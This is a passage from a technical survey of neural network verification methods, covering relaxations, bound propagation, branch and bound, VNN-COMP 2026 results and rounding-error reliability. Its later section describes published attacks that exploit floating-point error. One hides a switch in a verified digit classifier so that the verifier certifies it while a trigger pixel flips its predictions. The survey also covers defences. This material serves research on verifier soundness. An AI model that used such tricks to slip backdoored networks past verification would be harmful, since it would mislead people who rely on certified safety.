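| CORA | 5,242 | 0.16 s per network |

Five outputs need ten bounds, so the tightest method takes at least 43 minutes per network if it computes them one after another. Yang and colleagues computed the exact output sets for the same property in about 12 minutes per network, using eight processors. The two groups used different computers, but such a slow enclosure is hard to justify for networks with five inputs. It is easier to justify where exact sets cannot be computed. Khalife and colleagues also enclosed the outputs of an aircraft controller with 27 inputs, whose neurons use the smooth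 function tanh. They computed bounds for 180 directions in each of two planes, which took 28.5 seconds in total, and the bounds were about 6 per cent tighter than NNV's.

A different approach is to train the network so that its output range is easy to compute. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network f as the difference g − h of two smaller networks, neither of which ever decreases when an input increases. If the inputs lie in a box with lower corner p and upper corner q, then f lies between g(p) − h(q) and g(q) − h(p). Evaluating g and h at these two corners therefore bounds the output, however deep the networks are.

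The width of this range depends on the choice of g and h. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x from 0 to 2, whose true range is 0 to 1. Writing f as x − 2·max(0, x − 1) gives −2 to 2. Writing it as min(x, 1) − max(0, x − 1) gives −1 to 1. No other choice can give a narrower range, because the width is always at least the total amount by which f rises and falls, which is 2 here. To keep the range narrow, Fingerhut and colleagues add its width to the training loss.

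In Fingerhut and colleagues' tests on eight-layer networks, the computed range was on average 5 per cent wider than the range they found by sampling. For zonotopes the excess was 44 per cent, and the computation took 32 times as long. Zonotopes did better on two-layer networks, where their range was only 8 per cent too wide, while the new method's was almost six times as wide as the sampled one. Fingerhut and colleagues then applied a network repeatedly to predict the water levels in a system of tanks. Their enclosure stayed close to the sampled states, whereas a zonotope enclosure of an ordinary eight-layer network grew without limit. This was the only system they tested over several steps, and it suits the method because raising one water level never lowers another later on. The method also needs a network with this special structure, so it cannot verify one already trained in the usual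 way.

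## Bound propagation and branch and bound

Answering a single verification query requires much less information than an enclosure of the whole output set provides. In the small network, for example, any proven upper bound on s below 1.2 is enough to rule out s ≥ 1.2. The most successful verifiers of 2026 compute rough bounds quickly and split the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose. Both techniques are closely related to the integer programs of 2017.

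### The triangle relaxation

Consider an unstable ReLU with output x, whose pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Let b be 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. With separate lower and upper limits, the big-M constraints are:

- x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z
- x ≤ u·b
- x ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

The LP relaxation lets b take any value from 0 to 1. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed what remains after eliminating b. As b grows, the limit u·b rises and the limit z − l·(1 − b) falls. The output x can therefore be largest where the two limits are equal, at b = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value into x ≤ u·b gives

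x ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z, this inequality describes a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Ehlers had used these three inequalities as the linear approximation in Planet, and Tran and colleagues also use them in their single-star enclosures. With the same limits l and u, all three methods give the same description of a neuron.

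Using a single constant M instead of separate limits means setting l = −M and u = M, so the last inequality becomes x ≤ (z + M)/2. This bound can be far too loose. If z ranges from −1 to 100, M has to be 100, and at z = 0 the relaxed output can be as high as 50, while the triangle with the correct limits allows at most 0.99.

Bunel and colleagues compared the two encodings on the ACAS Xu networks and found that the common M used by Cheng and colleagues and by Lomuscio and Maganti performed worse than separate limits. Replacing the limits from linear programs with interval bounds hurt performance more and made the solver much slower.

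The small network shows how much the description of the ReLUs matters. Its inputs lie within r of zero, and a proof that s stays below 1.2 certifies the radius r:

| Description of the ReLUs | Upper bound on s | At r = 0.5 | Certified radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2r | 1.0 | below 0.6 |
| Triangle | 3r | 1.5 | below 0.4 |
| Interval bounds | 4r | 2.0 | below 0.3 |
| Relaxed big-M constraints with M = 100 | r + 100 | 100.5 | none |

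A solver that starts from the last row can still reach the right answer by branching, but its first bound gives it no help.

### Linear bounds without a linear program

Even one linear program per neuron takes too long for large networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, avoided linear programs altogether with a method called Fast-Lin. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

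u·z/(u − l) ≤ x ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Fast-Lin finds an upper bound on an output by working backwards from the last layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's values. Repeating this step layer by layer produces a linear function of the inputs. The maximum of this function over a box of radius r is its value at the centre plus r times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

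For the small network with r = 0.5, the two upper lines add up to x1 + 1, so the maximum is 1.5, the same as with a linear program. The input x2 cancels out because it has opposite effects on the two neurons. Interval bounds do not account for this cancellation, so they give 2.0.

The lines for each layer depend on the limits l and u of its neurons, so Fast-Lin first applies the same procedure to each earlier layer in turn. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication.

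The method also covers Euclidean distance, which Lomuscio and Maganti's theorem does not. Only the last step changes, with r now multiplying the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. In the small network, each pre-activation then lies between −1.41·r and 1.41·r, and s is at most 2.41·r. This proves that every Euclidean radius up to 0.497 is safe, while the true safe radius is 0.6.

The lower line does not have to be parallel to the upper one, because any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. For the small network, Fast-Lin's slope of 0.5 gives s ≥ x1, which allows s to be −0.5. A slope of 0 gives s ≥ 0, which is exact. CROWN, the method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), chooses the lines separately for each neuron and includes Fast-Lin as a special case. It also bounds smooth functions such as tanh and the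 arctangent, for which Cheng and colleagues had needed quadratic constraints.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. DeepPoly also drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. They used it to prove for the first time that a classifier withstands image rotations that involve interpolating between pixels.

Weng and colleagues tested their bounds on classifiers of handwritten digits. For each of 100 images they picked a wrong class at random and looked for the largest pixel change that certainly does not produce that class. The averages were:

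| Network | Fast-Lin | Linear programs | Exact (Reluplex) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.031 | 0.034 | – | 0.129 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.022 | 0.024 | – | 0.148 |

On the larger two-layer network, Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image, while the linear programs took 21 seconds and gave a bound only 10 per cent higher. Where the exact distance is known, both methods' bounds are too low by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and the attack came much closer. Adding a third layer to the larger network widens the gap between Fast-Lin and the attack from a factor of 4 to almost 7, but without exact values nobody can say how much of this is due to the bound.

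Fast-Lip, another method from Weng and colleagues, sometimes did better when perturbations were measured by the sum of all pixel changes, as Cheng and colleagues had done. It bounds how fast the gap between two class scores can change near the image by computing the steepest possible effect of each pixel over the unstable neurons. Dividing the gap by this rate gives a certified distance, as in the lower bound (ln α)/L on maximum resilience. On the larger two-layer network, Fast-Lip certified a distance of 5.1, compared with 4.5 for linear programs and 3.9 for Fast-Lin. The attack needed a total change of 17.3.

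Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the safe radius in this norm to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons (ln n is about 9 for 10,000 neurons). The theorem concerns the worst case as n grows, so it does not rule out good bounds on particular networks.

### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

By 2019, many such methods existed. Some derived their bounds directly from the network's constraints, while others started from the dual problem, a second linear program whose every feasible solution bounds the optimal value of the first. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that for ReLU networks none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every neuron. Starting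 from the dual does not tighten the bound, because both programs have the same optimal value.

The remaining question was how good this best case is. Salman and colleagues solved a linear program for the lower and upper limit of every hidden neuron, and then another for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. These are the results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns give the share of test images for which each method failed to rule out an error:

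| Training | Pixel change | Errors found | MILP | Best triangle bounds | Fast triangle bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Limit from a linear program | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the second row, the MILP solver proved 65.63 per cent of the images safe, and the best triangle bounds proved 38.41 per cent. At least 27 per cent of the images are therefore safe but can't be proved so by any method that uses triangle bounds. The true share may be larger, because the solver had at most an hour per image and left many undecided.

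Salman and colleagues also compared certified distances on ten images per data set. For digit networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the certified distance was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance found by an attack. This comparison measures the limit less directly, because the attack's distance may be larger than the true one.

The third network in the table behaves differently because its training rewarded good triangle bounds. Training can make even much cruder bounds useful. Salman and colleagues point to networks trained with plain interval bounds, whose verified accuracy was among the best at the time. Loose bounds are therefore less of a problem if the network can still be trained than if it is already finished.

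The limit depends on describing each ReLU only by its pre-activation and output. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it with a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time, but relates its output to the separate inputs instead of only to their weighted sum. In the small network with r = 0.5, the first ReLU satisfies h1 ≤ x2 + 0.5, because x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 + 0.5 is never negative. Similarly, h2 ≤ 0.5 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives s ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum. The triangle allows 1.5 because it replaces these bounds with averages. In deeper networks, the tighter relaxation is usually not exact, because the hidden layers introduce further errors.

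Other methods, such as the quadratic enclosures of Khalife and colleagues, constrain several neurons together. Another option is to keep the triangles and split the problem into cases.

### SMT and MILP solvers as branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues argued that verifiers based on SMT solvers and those based on integer programming, which looked like competing approaches in 2017, both perform branch and bound. They first rewrite every query as a question about the minimum of a single output, adding layers to the network if the property combines several conditions. In the small network, that output would be 1.2 − s, and a positive minimum proves that the network still predicts class A.

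A branch-and-bound verifier then needs a way of bounding this output on part of the problem, a rule for splitting a part in two, and an order in which to examine the parts. Reluplex, Planet and the new verifier that Bunel and colleagues built make different choices:

| | Reluplex | Planet | Bunel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation of an unstable ReLU | x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ u | triangle | triangle, recomputed for every part |
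| What it splits | ReLUs that it has repaired often | ReLUs, in no special order | the range of one input |
| Search for a witness | repairs values one at a time | stops when every ReLU has a state | tries random inputs in each part |
| Use of failed branches | conflict analysis | conflict analysis | none |

A MILP solver also uses branch and bound. It computes bounds from the relaxed big-M constraints and splits on the binary variables. The main contribution of the SMT tradition is learning from conflicts, as Planet does. Without this, branch and bound may try the same failed combination of ReLU states again in another branch.

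Reluplex's relaxation is the weakest in the table. On its own, it lets s reach 2.0 for r = 0.5, no better than interval bounds, and Reluplex compensates by tightening the limits during the search. With triangles, splitting on the two ReLUs brings every case below 1.2 after five bounds. Lomuscio and Maganti's program takes the same five steps, where M = 1 gives the same triangles.

Splitting the inputs also works, because smaller ranges give smaller triangles. The verifier needs nine bounds if it always halves the longer side of the box, starting with x1, and seven if it compares the possible splits and chooses the one with the better worst case.

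Bunel and colleagues used the second rule. Their verifier uses a fast bound, without linear programming, to estimate the effect of splitting each input. It solves linear programs only for the split it selects. On 188 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, it settled 98.4 per cent within an hour each. Reluplex settled 79.3 per cent in two hours, and the new verifier reached that share about a hundred times faster.

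Splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference by itself, but choosing the split carefully reduced the number of parts by about a factor of ten on a sample of 20 queries. Recomputing the triangles after every split also helped greatly, especially on deep networks, because tighter bounds in one layer improve those in all later layers. Planet keeps its original triangles and needs only 1.5 milliseconds per part, while the new verifier takes 1.8 seconds. The extra time was worthwhile because there were far fewer parts to examine.

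Bunel and colleagues also trained a family of networks that differ in one respect at a time. Queries became harder for every verifier as the number of inputs or neurons grew. They were hardest when the property was barely true or barely false, as in the last steps of a binary search for a safe radius.

Splitting inputs suits the ACAS Xu networks but not image classifiers, which have far more inputs. A later paper from the same group, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), therefore returned to splitting ReLUs and introduced a rule for choosing them that works on convolutional networks with many inputs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) treated the advantage of ReLU splits on such networks as settled and considered only those splits.

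### How α,β-CROWN works

The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces most of the linear programs in branch and bound with bound propagation. Bound propagation relies on matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) can perform for many branches at the same time.

The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. CROWN selects them by a fixed rule, but any value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the bound, which remains sound whenever the optimisation stops. The same optimisation also adjusts the slopes used to compute the hidden layers' own limits.

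The β accounts for the restrictions that branching places on the inputs. Fixing a ReLU as on or off changes its formula and limits the inputs to those that put it in that state. Ordinary bound propagation can use the new formula, but when run over a box, it ignores the limit on the inputs.

In the small network with r = 0.5, when the first ReLU is on and the second is off, the difference h2 − h1 equals −(x1 + x2). Its maximum over the whole box is 1, at (−0.5, −0.5), but that input is outside the branch because the first ReLU is on only where x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The maximum within the branch is 0. Both ReLUs are already fixed, so no further ReLU split could correct the bound of 1.

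For any β ≥ 0, the term β·(x1 + x2) is never negative on this branch. Adding it to the expression therefore still gives a valid upper bound:

−(x1 + x2) + β·(x1 + x2) = (β − 1)·(x1 + x2).

Over the box, this is at most |β − 1|. With β = 1 the bound is 0, which is exact. Each split adds one such multiplier, and gradient ascent can find good values for the multipliers and the slopes together.

Cutting planes tighten the bounds further. A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation violate. The inequalities h1 ≤ x2 + 0.5 and h2 ≤ 0.5 − x2 from above are examples. Closed branches can also supply cuts. If a verifier has shown that no witness has the first ReLU on and the second off, the binary variables of any witness must satisfy b1 ≤ b2, and this inequality holds in every other branch. Planet records the same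 information as a logical rule. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

In 2025 the team added a technique called Clip-and-Verify, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It removes inputs that the current bound already proves safe, then recomputes the limits for the rest. In the small network with r = 0.5, the first bound is s ≤ x1 + 1, which reaches 1.2 only where x1 is at least 0.2. Restricting x1 to the range from 0.2 to 0.5 shrinks the triangles and gives a new bound of (2·x1 + 0.6)/1.3, which reaches 1.2 only where x1 is at least 0.48. On the narrow strip that remains, s is at most 1.02, so three bounds settle the query without a split. For networks that certify the stability of a controller, the team reports that the technique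 cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses integer programming. It builds a MILP in the form used by Tjeng and colleagues, with neuron bounds from its own bound propagation, and passes it to the solver Gurobi. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) had already combined the two approaches. It relies mainly on fast enclosures and refines them with linear or integer programs.

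### The 2026 competition

The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, gives a broad picture of how well these methods work. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. The networks range from small synthetic ones with about a hundred weights and biases to the image classifier VGG16, with 138 million. Each benchmark is worth 100 points to the tool that does best on it, so the highest possible total is 2,400. The table includes the first seven places and two lower ones that help to interpret them:

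| Place | Tool | Score | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 |
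| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the queries and also won in 2025. It came first on all six benchmarks of a smaller second track as well.

Vibecheck, a new tool, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the techniques in this field, including zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes, integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Wehbe and Bak were also on the team behind nnenum, an older tool based on star sets that runs without a GPU and came eleventh. Neither of the top two tools had more than one incorrect result, although a verifier written largely by an AI system might be expected to contain errors that make it unsound.

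PyRAT relies on zonotopes and splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on large ones. Like Planet, NeuralSAT combines a SAT solver that learns from conflicts with an abstraction of the network that checks each combination of states. It proved more properties than PyRAT but had 94 incorrect results, counting violations reported without a valid witness. Each incorrect result carries a heavy penalty. Bright comes from the University of Kent, and one of its two developers, Elena Botoeva, earlier worked on Venus. It can pass difficult branches to a MILP solver. So far it supports only ReLU networks and it took part in 11 benchmarks, so its seventh place understates how well it performed.

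SuperSimple, a baseline built by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, shows what is possible without branching. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each, and stops if they fail. It found 85 per cent as many violations as the winner but proved only 27 per cent as many properties. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks on which it had no results, since it is listed for only 17. Even so, the extra work in the leading tools matters much more for proving properties than for finding violations.

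The totals in the table need some care because the number of queries differs so much between benchmarks. Almost a third of the queries come from one sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have 128 ReLUs and 30 inputs, while VGG16 accounts for only 18 queries. The score corrects for this by giving every benchmark the same weight.

The competition also changed its query language. Queries can now refer to several networks, or to the same network more than once, as a program with two copies of a network requires. The earlier version could not express such queries, which partly explains why the competition had concentrated on questions about a single copy.

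Another benchmark shows where the best methods still run out of time. Its networks classify small photographs, and their training aimed at robustness that a verifier can prove. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results for the photographs that Tjeng and colleagues had also used were:

| Pixel change | Network | Correct without disturbance | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
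|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Progress since 2017 has been large. The biggest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified classified only 27 per cent of these photographs correctly even without a disturbance, while the standard network in the third row classifies 35 per cent correctly under every permitted change of 8/255. Much of this progress comes from better training, along with faster verifiers.

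For changes of 2/255, the wider network is more accurate on unaltered images, but the verifier proves robustness for a smaller share of its images, by 5.8 percentage points. The network may be less robust, or the verifier may have timed out on more images that are robust. The share of timeouts is 7.8 points higher, which is enough to account for the whole difference.

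## Rounding errors and the reliability of exact answers

The theorems behind the 2017 encodings concern real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. A verifier can therefore go wrong if its solver makes an error or if the network that a car runs computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Lomuscio and Maganti's slack variables were an early safeguard against such errors, but not a guaranteed one.

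### When zero is not quite zero

Because of rounding, a MILP solver must allow small constraint violations. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, its solver by default treats a variable as an integer if its value is within 0.00001 of an integer, and accepts a constraint if the violation is at most 0.000001. A big-M constraint can turn the integer tolerance into a much larger error.

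Suppose M is 10,000, the value Cheng and colleagues used as their baseline, and a ReLU has a pre-activation of −5. The ReLU is off, so δ should be 1 in Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding, and the constraint x ≤ M·(1 − δ) should force the output to zero. But the solver also accepts δ = 0.99999. The constraint then allows

x ≤ 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1,

so a neuron that should be off can output 0.1. In the same way, δ = 0.00001 lets a neuron that is on output 0.1 more than its pre-activation.

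This is enough to change the result for the small network. With r = 0.5, the input (0.5, 0.5) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. With the leak, the program also allows h1 = 1.1 and h2 = 0.1, so s reaches 1.2 and class B ties with class A. The solver may then report a violation at r = 0.5, although the safe radius is 0.6. It will not necessarily do so, because its search does not target solutions that exploit its tolerances.

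The best remedy is a smaller M. With M = 1, which is large enough for this query, the leak shrinks to 0.00001. Tight bounds on the neurons allow a smaller M, so they make a MILP more reliable as well as faster. Lowering the integrality tolerance also reduces the leak, but Gurobi warns that this often takes much more time and has limited success. Constraints that need no M, like those Maganti tried, may be more accurate but are often slower.

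### False counterexamples and false proofs

The leak adds behaviours that the real network does not have, so it can create false counterexamples. These are easy to detect by running the network on them. The small network gives s = 1.0 on (0.5, 0.5), which shows that this counterexample is false. The query remains open because a real counterexample may exist elsewhere, but nobody has wrongly trusted the network. In a program that minimises a distance, the extra behaviours can make the result too small but never too large, as with Cheng and colleagues' approximation of the arctangent.

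Errors that remove real behaviours are more dangerous because they can create false proofs. A verifier might round a neuron's upper limit down and so exclude an input that matters, or the solver might wrongly conclude that a branch has no solution. Gurobi made the second kind of error on a linear program with a known optimum after its variables were rescaled by factors of up to 10^8. Rescaling changes only the variables' units, so the problem stays the same in exact arithmetic, but the solver stopped almost at once and reported that the program was infeasible or unbounded. In verification, an infeasible program means that the property holds.

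A proof can be false even when the solver makes no mistake. If the true score of class B stays just below that of class A, rounding in the deployed network can push it above. In both cases, running the network on a few inputs is unlikely to reveal the error.

### Attacks on a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can find such inputs systematically. They attacked MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier, without changing the network. First they dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, and dimming it by another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail. Then they used MIPVerify to find the permitted input on which the correct class had the smallest lead. Finally, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding errors in the network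 changed its classification.

They did this for 32 images of digits and 32 colour photographs. For each image they tested five implementations of the network's convolutional layers, all mathematically equivalent but with different rounding errors. In 82 of the 320 cases they found a misclassified input that MIPVerify had ruled out. Of these, 32 came from one implementation that uses Winograd convolution, a faster but less accurate algorithm.

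Jia and Rinard moved every image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the figure of 82 in 320 does not estimate how often ordinary proofs are wrong. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors there because they can prove robustness right up to the edge. The incomplete method CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. CROWN still wrongly certified a network that Jia and Rinard designed with a neuron that stays off in exact arithmetic but switches on through rounding.

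Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed their own networks, and their errors were not confined to borderline inputs. They used the fact that 64-bit numbers have about 16 significant digits. Adding 1 to 10^17 gives 10^17 again, because the 1 is lost in rounding. The result of a sum therefore depends on its order:

- (10^17 − 10^17) + 1 = 1
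- (10^17 + 1) − 10^17 = 0

Their network contains a neuron that computes this sum on part of its input range. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver gets 0 and so misses a region of inputs that belong to another class. Zombori and colleagues built 8,500 versions of this network and ran MIPVerify on each with three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). All three missed the counterexamples in every version.

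A weight of 10^17 is easy to spot, but the attacker can spread it over many layers as smaller weights that multiply together. With 50 layers, weights of around 2 are enough to produce 2^54, the smallest factor tested. For that factor, MIPVerify still gave wrong answers on more than 92 per cent of the disguised networks with all three solvers.

Zombori and colleagues then used the neuron as a hidden switch in a digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the altered network replaces each predicted digit with the next one. That pixel is black in every image in the data set, so ordinary tests never trigger the switch. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38 per cent of the images, the same as for the original network, but the correct figure was 100 per cent.

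Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This stopped the two huge weights from cancelling and did not affect the classifier's accuracy. In about half of the cases, the switch then stays off permanently. In the rest it still works, but the verifier can detect it, and MIPVerify found a counterexample for 98.3 per cent of the test images. The defence is only known to work against this attack, and they expect other attacks to be possible.

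The same kind of sum can also undermine the guarantee of a verifier that makes no errors. The verifier correctly proves that the sum is 1 in real arithmetic, but a machine that rounds can get 0, depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. An attacker could build a network that uses this difference to give the certified outputs on one machine and swap its classes on another. The proof would be correct only for the mathematical model. This is harder to rule out on graphics processors, which split long sums into parts and may add them in a different order on each run.

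### Margins, safe rounding and exact arithmetic

The simplest precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. This takes almost no extra computation and would probably defeat attacks that rely on borderline inputs. But Jia and Rinard point out that this precaution guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the verifier's error is smaller than the margin. No reasonable margin would have been enough for Zombori and colleagues' network.

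Safe rounding uses a proven error limit instead of a guessed one. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them. It can also allow for rounding errors in the network's own arithmetic. If a neuron adds up 784 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the total rounding error is at most about 0.005 per cent of the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For the sum with 10^17, the allowance in 64-bit arithmetic would be more than 10, far larger than the 1 that the attack hides, so the attack could not produce a false proof.

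DeepPoly and some related methods already round safely. In a MILP verifier, both the solver and the code that prepares its constraints would have to round safely too. Safe rounding loosens the bounds slightly and leaves some borderline queries undecided. A more serious limitation is that the error allowance assumes a particular way of computing the network. Winograd convolution does not simply add up the original products, and some accelerators use lower-precision numbers, so a proof for one implementation may be invalid for another. Jia and Rinard therefore want sound verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover.

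Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by working with fractions. Some MILP solvers do this, but Jia and Rinard doubted that they would be fast enough for neural networks. The verifier would also have to compute every neuron bound exactly. Even then, the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that supports it.

Another way to get exact results is to change the network. Suppose all neuron outputs are multiples of one step size and all weights are multiples of another. Each product of an output and a weight is then a multiple of the two step sizes multiplied together, and so is each sum of these products. If the rounding error is always less than half of that combined step, rounding the result to the nearest multiple removes the error. The verifier and the deployed network then compute exactly the same values. However,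 engineers have to design and train the network this way from the start, and researchers know less about making such networks robust.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also record why each branch has no solution, so that a much simpler program can check its reasoning. Linear inequalities contradict one another exactly when some combination of them, each multiplied by a non-negative number, produces an impossible statement. In the small network with r = 0.5, consider the branch where both ReLUs are on. A violation would require:

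- x1 ≤ 0.5
- −2·x1 ≤ −1.2

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −0.2, which is impossible. The multipliers 2 and 1 are therefore a certificate that this branch contains no witness. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) requires a checker to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the number left on the right is negative. This takes only multiplication and addition, which a computer can do exactly with fractions. The solver may round freely while searching for the multipliers, because the check does not depend on how they were found.

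A complete proof needs a certificate for every closed branch and a check that the branches cover all cases. The constraints must also be justified, because an incorrect upper bound on a neuron could rule out a real witness. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* therefore also attaches certificates to tightened bounds and learned cuts.

The main drawback of proofs is their size. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes them as often too large to be practical. Its best method removes facts that the verifier derived but did not need. This made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but verification took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

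Few verifiers produce proofs, and most of those that do use their own formats. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver that records its reasoning, and writes proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. The proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases, but not all.

The checker must be reliable too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can also make rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a better solution, a checker written in a language that also let its developers prove it correct. Proving a whole verifier correct in this way would be nearly infeasible because verifiers are so large and complex. A certificate still applies to the network in real arithmetic,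 so it does not protect against rounding errors in the deployed network.

### Test cases with known answers

Each certificate covers only one verdict, but developers also want to know whether the verifier itself contains errors. For most benchmark queries nobody knows the right answer, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) addresses this with queries known to have a hidden counterexample, for which a verdict of "holds" must be wrong.

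*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach. Its framework, VeriStress-GT, builds queries whose properties are supposed to hold by construction. In one type, at least one ReLU in each pair is always on, which is the kind of dependency Venus looks for. This keeps the correct class ahead, but a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately may miss the dependency. For other queries, the framework uses a MILP to compute a network's exact safe radius and sets the permitted disturbance slightly below it.

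Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 queries, with a limit of ten minutes each:

| Verifier | Proved | False counterexamples | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Many of the verifiers' false counterexamples have been attributed to numerical tolerances. For example, several verifiers reported a violation when the disturbance was 0.999 times the exact radius.

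The reference radius also comes from a numerical solver, though, and Troxell and colleagues do not specify which one or its tolerances. If the radius is 0.01, a disturbance of 0.999 times the radius is only 0.00001 smaller, a difference equal to Gurobi's integrality tolerance. A leak through a big-M constraint would make the computed radius too small, and the property would still hold. But if the solver wrongly discarded a branch, or stopped before it found the nearest misclassified input, the radius would be too large and the "false" counterexample might be real. Evaluating the reported input in exact arithmetic would show whether it is.

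Most of the other types of query do not have this problem because their answers follow from algebra. The exceptions are 22 queries about networks with polynomial activation functions. For each of these, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically from 50 random starting points for misclassified inputs and kept the query if they found none, although such a search can miss a misclassified input that exists.

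They also tested disturbances larger than the exact radius, for which the correct verdict is "violated". This exposed a bug in a widely used verifier that they do not name. The verifier ran a separate MILP for each rival class to check whether that class could win, but it reported only the last result. If an earlier class could win and the last one could not, it declared the network safe. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

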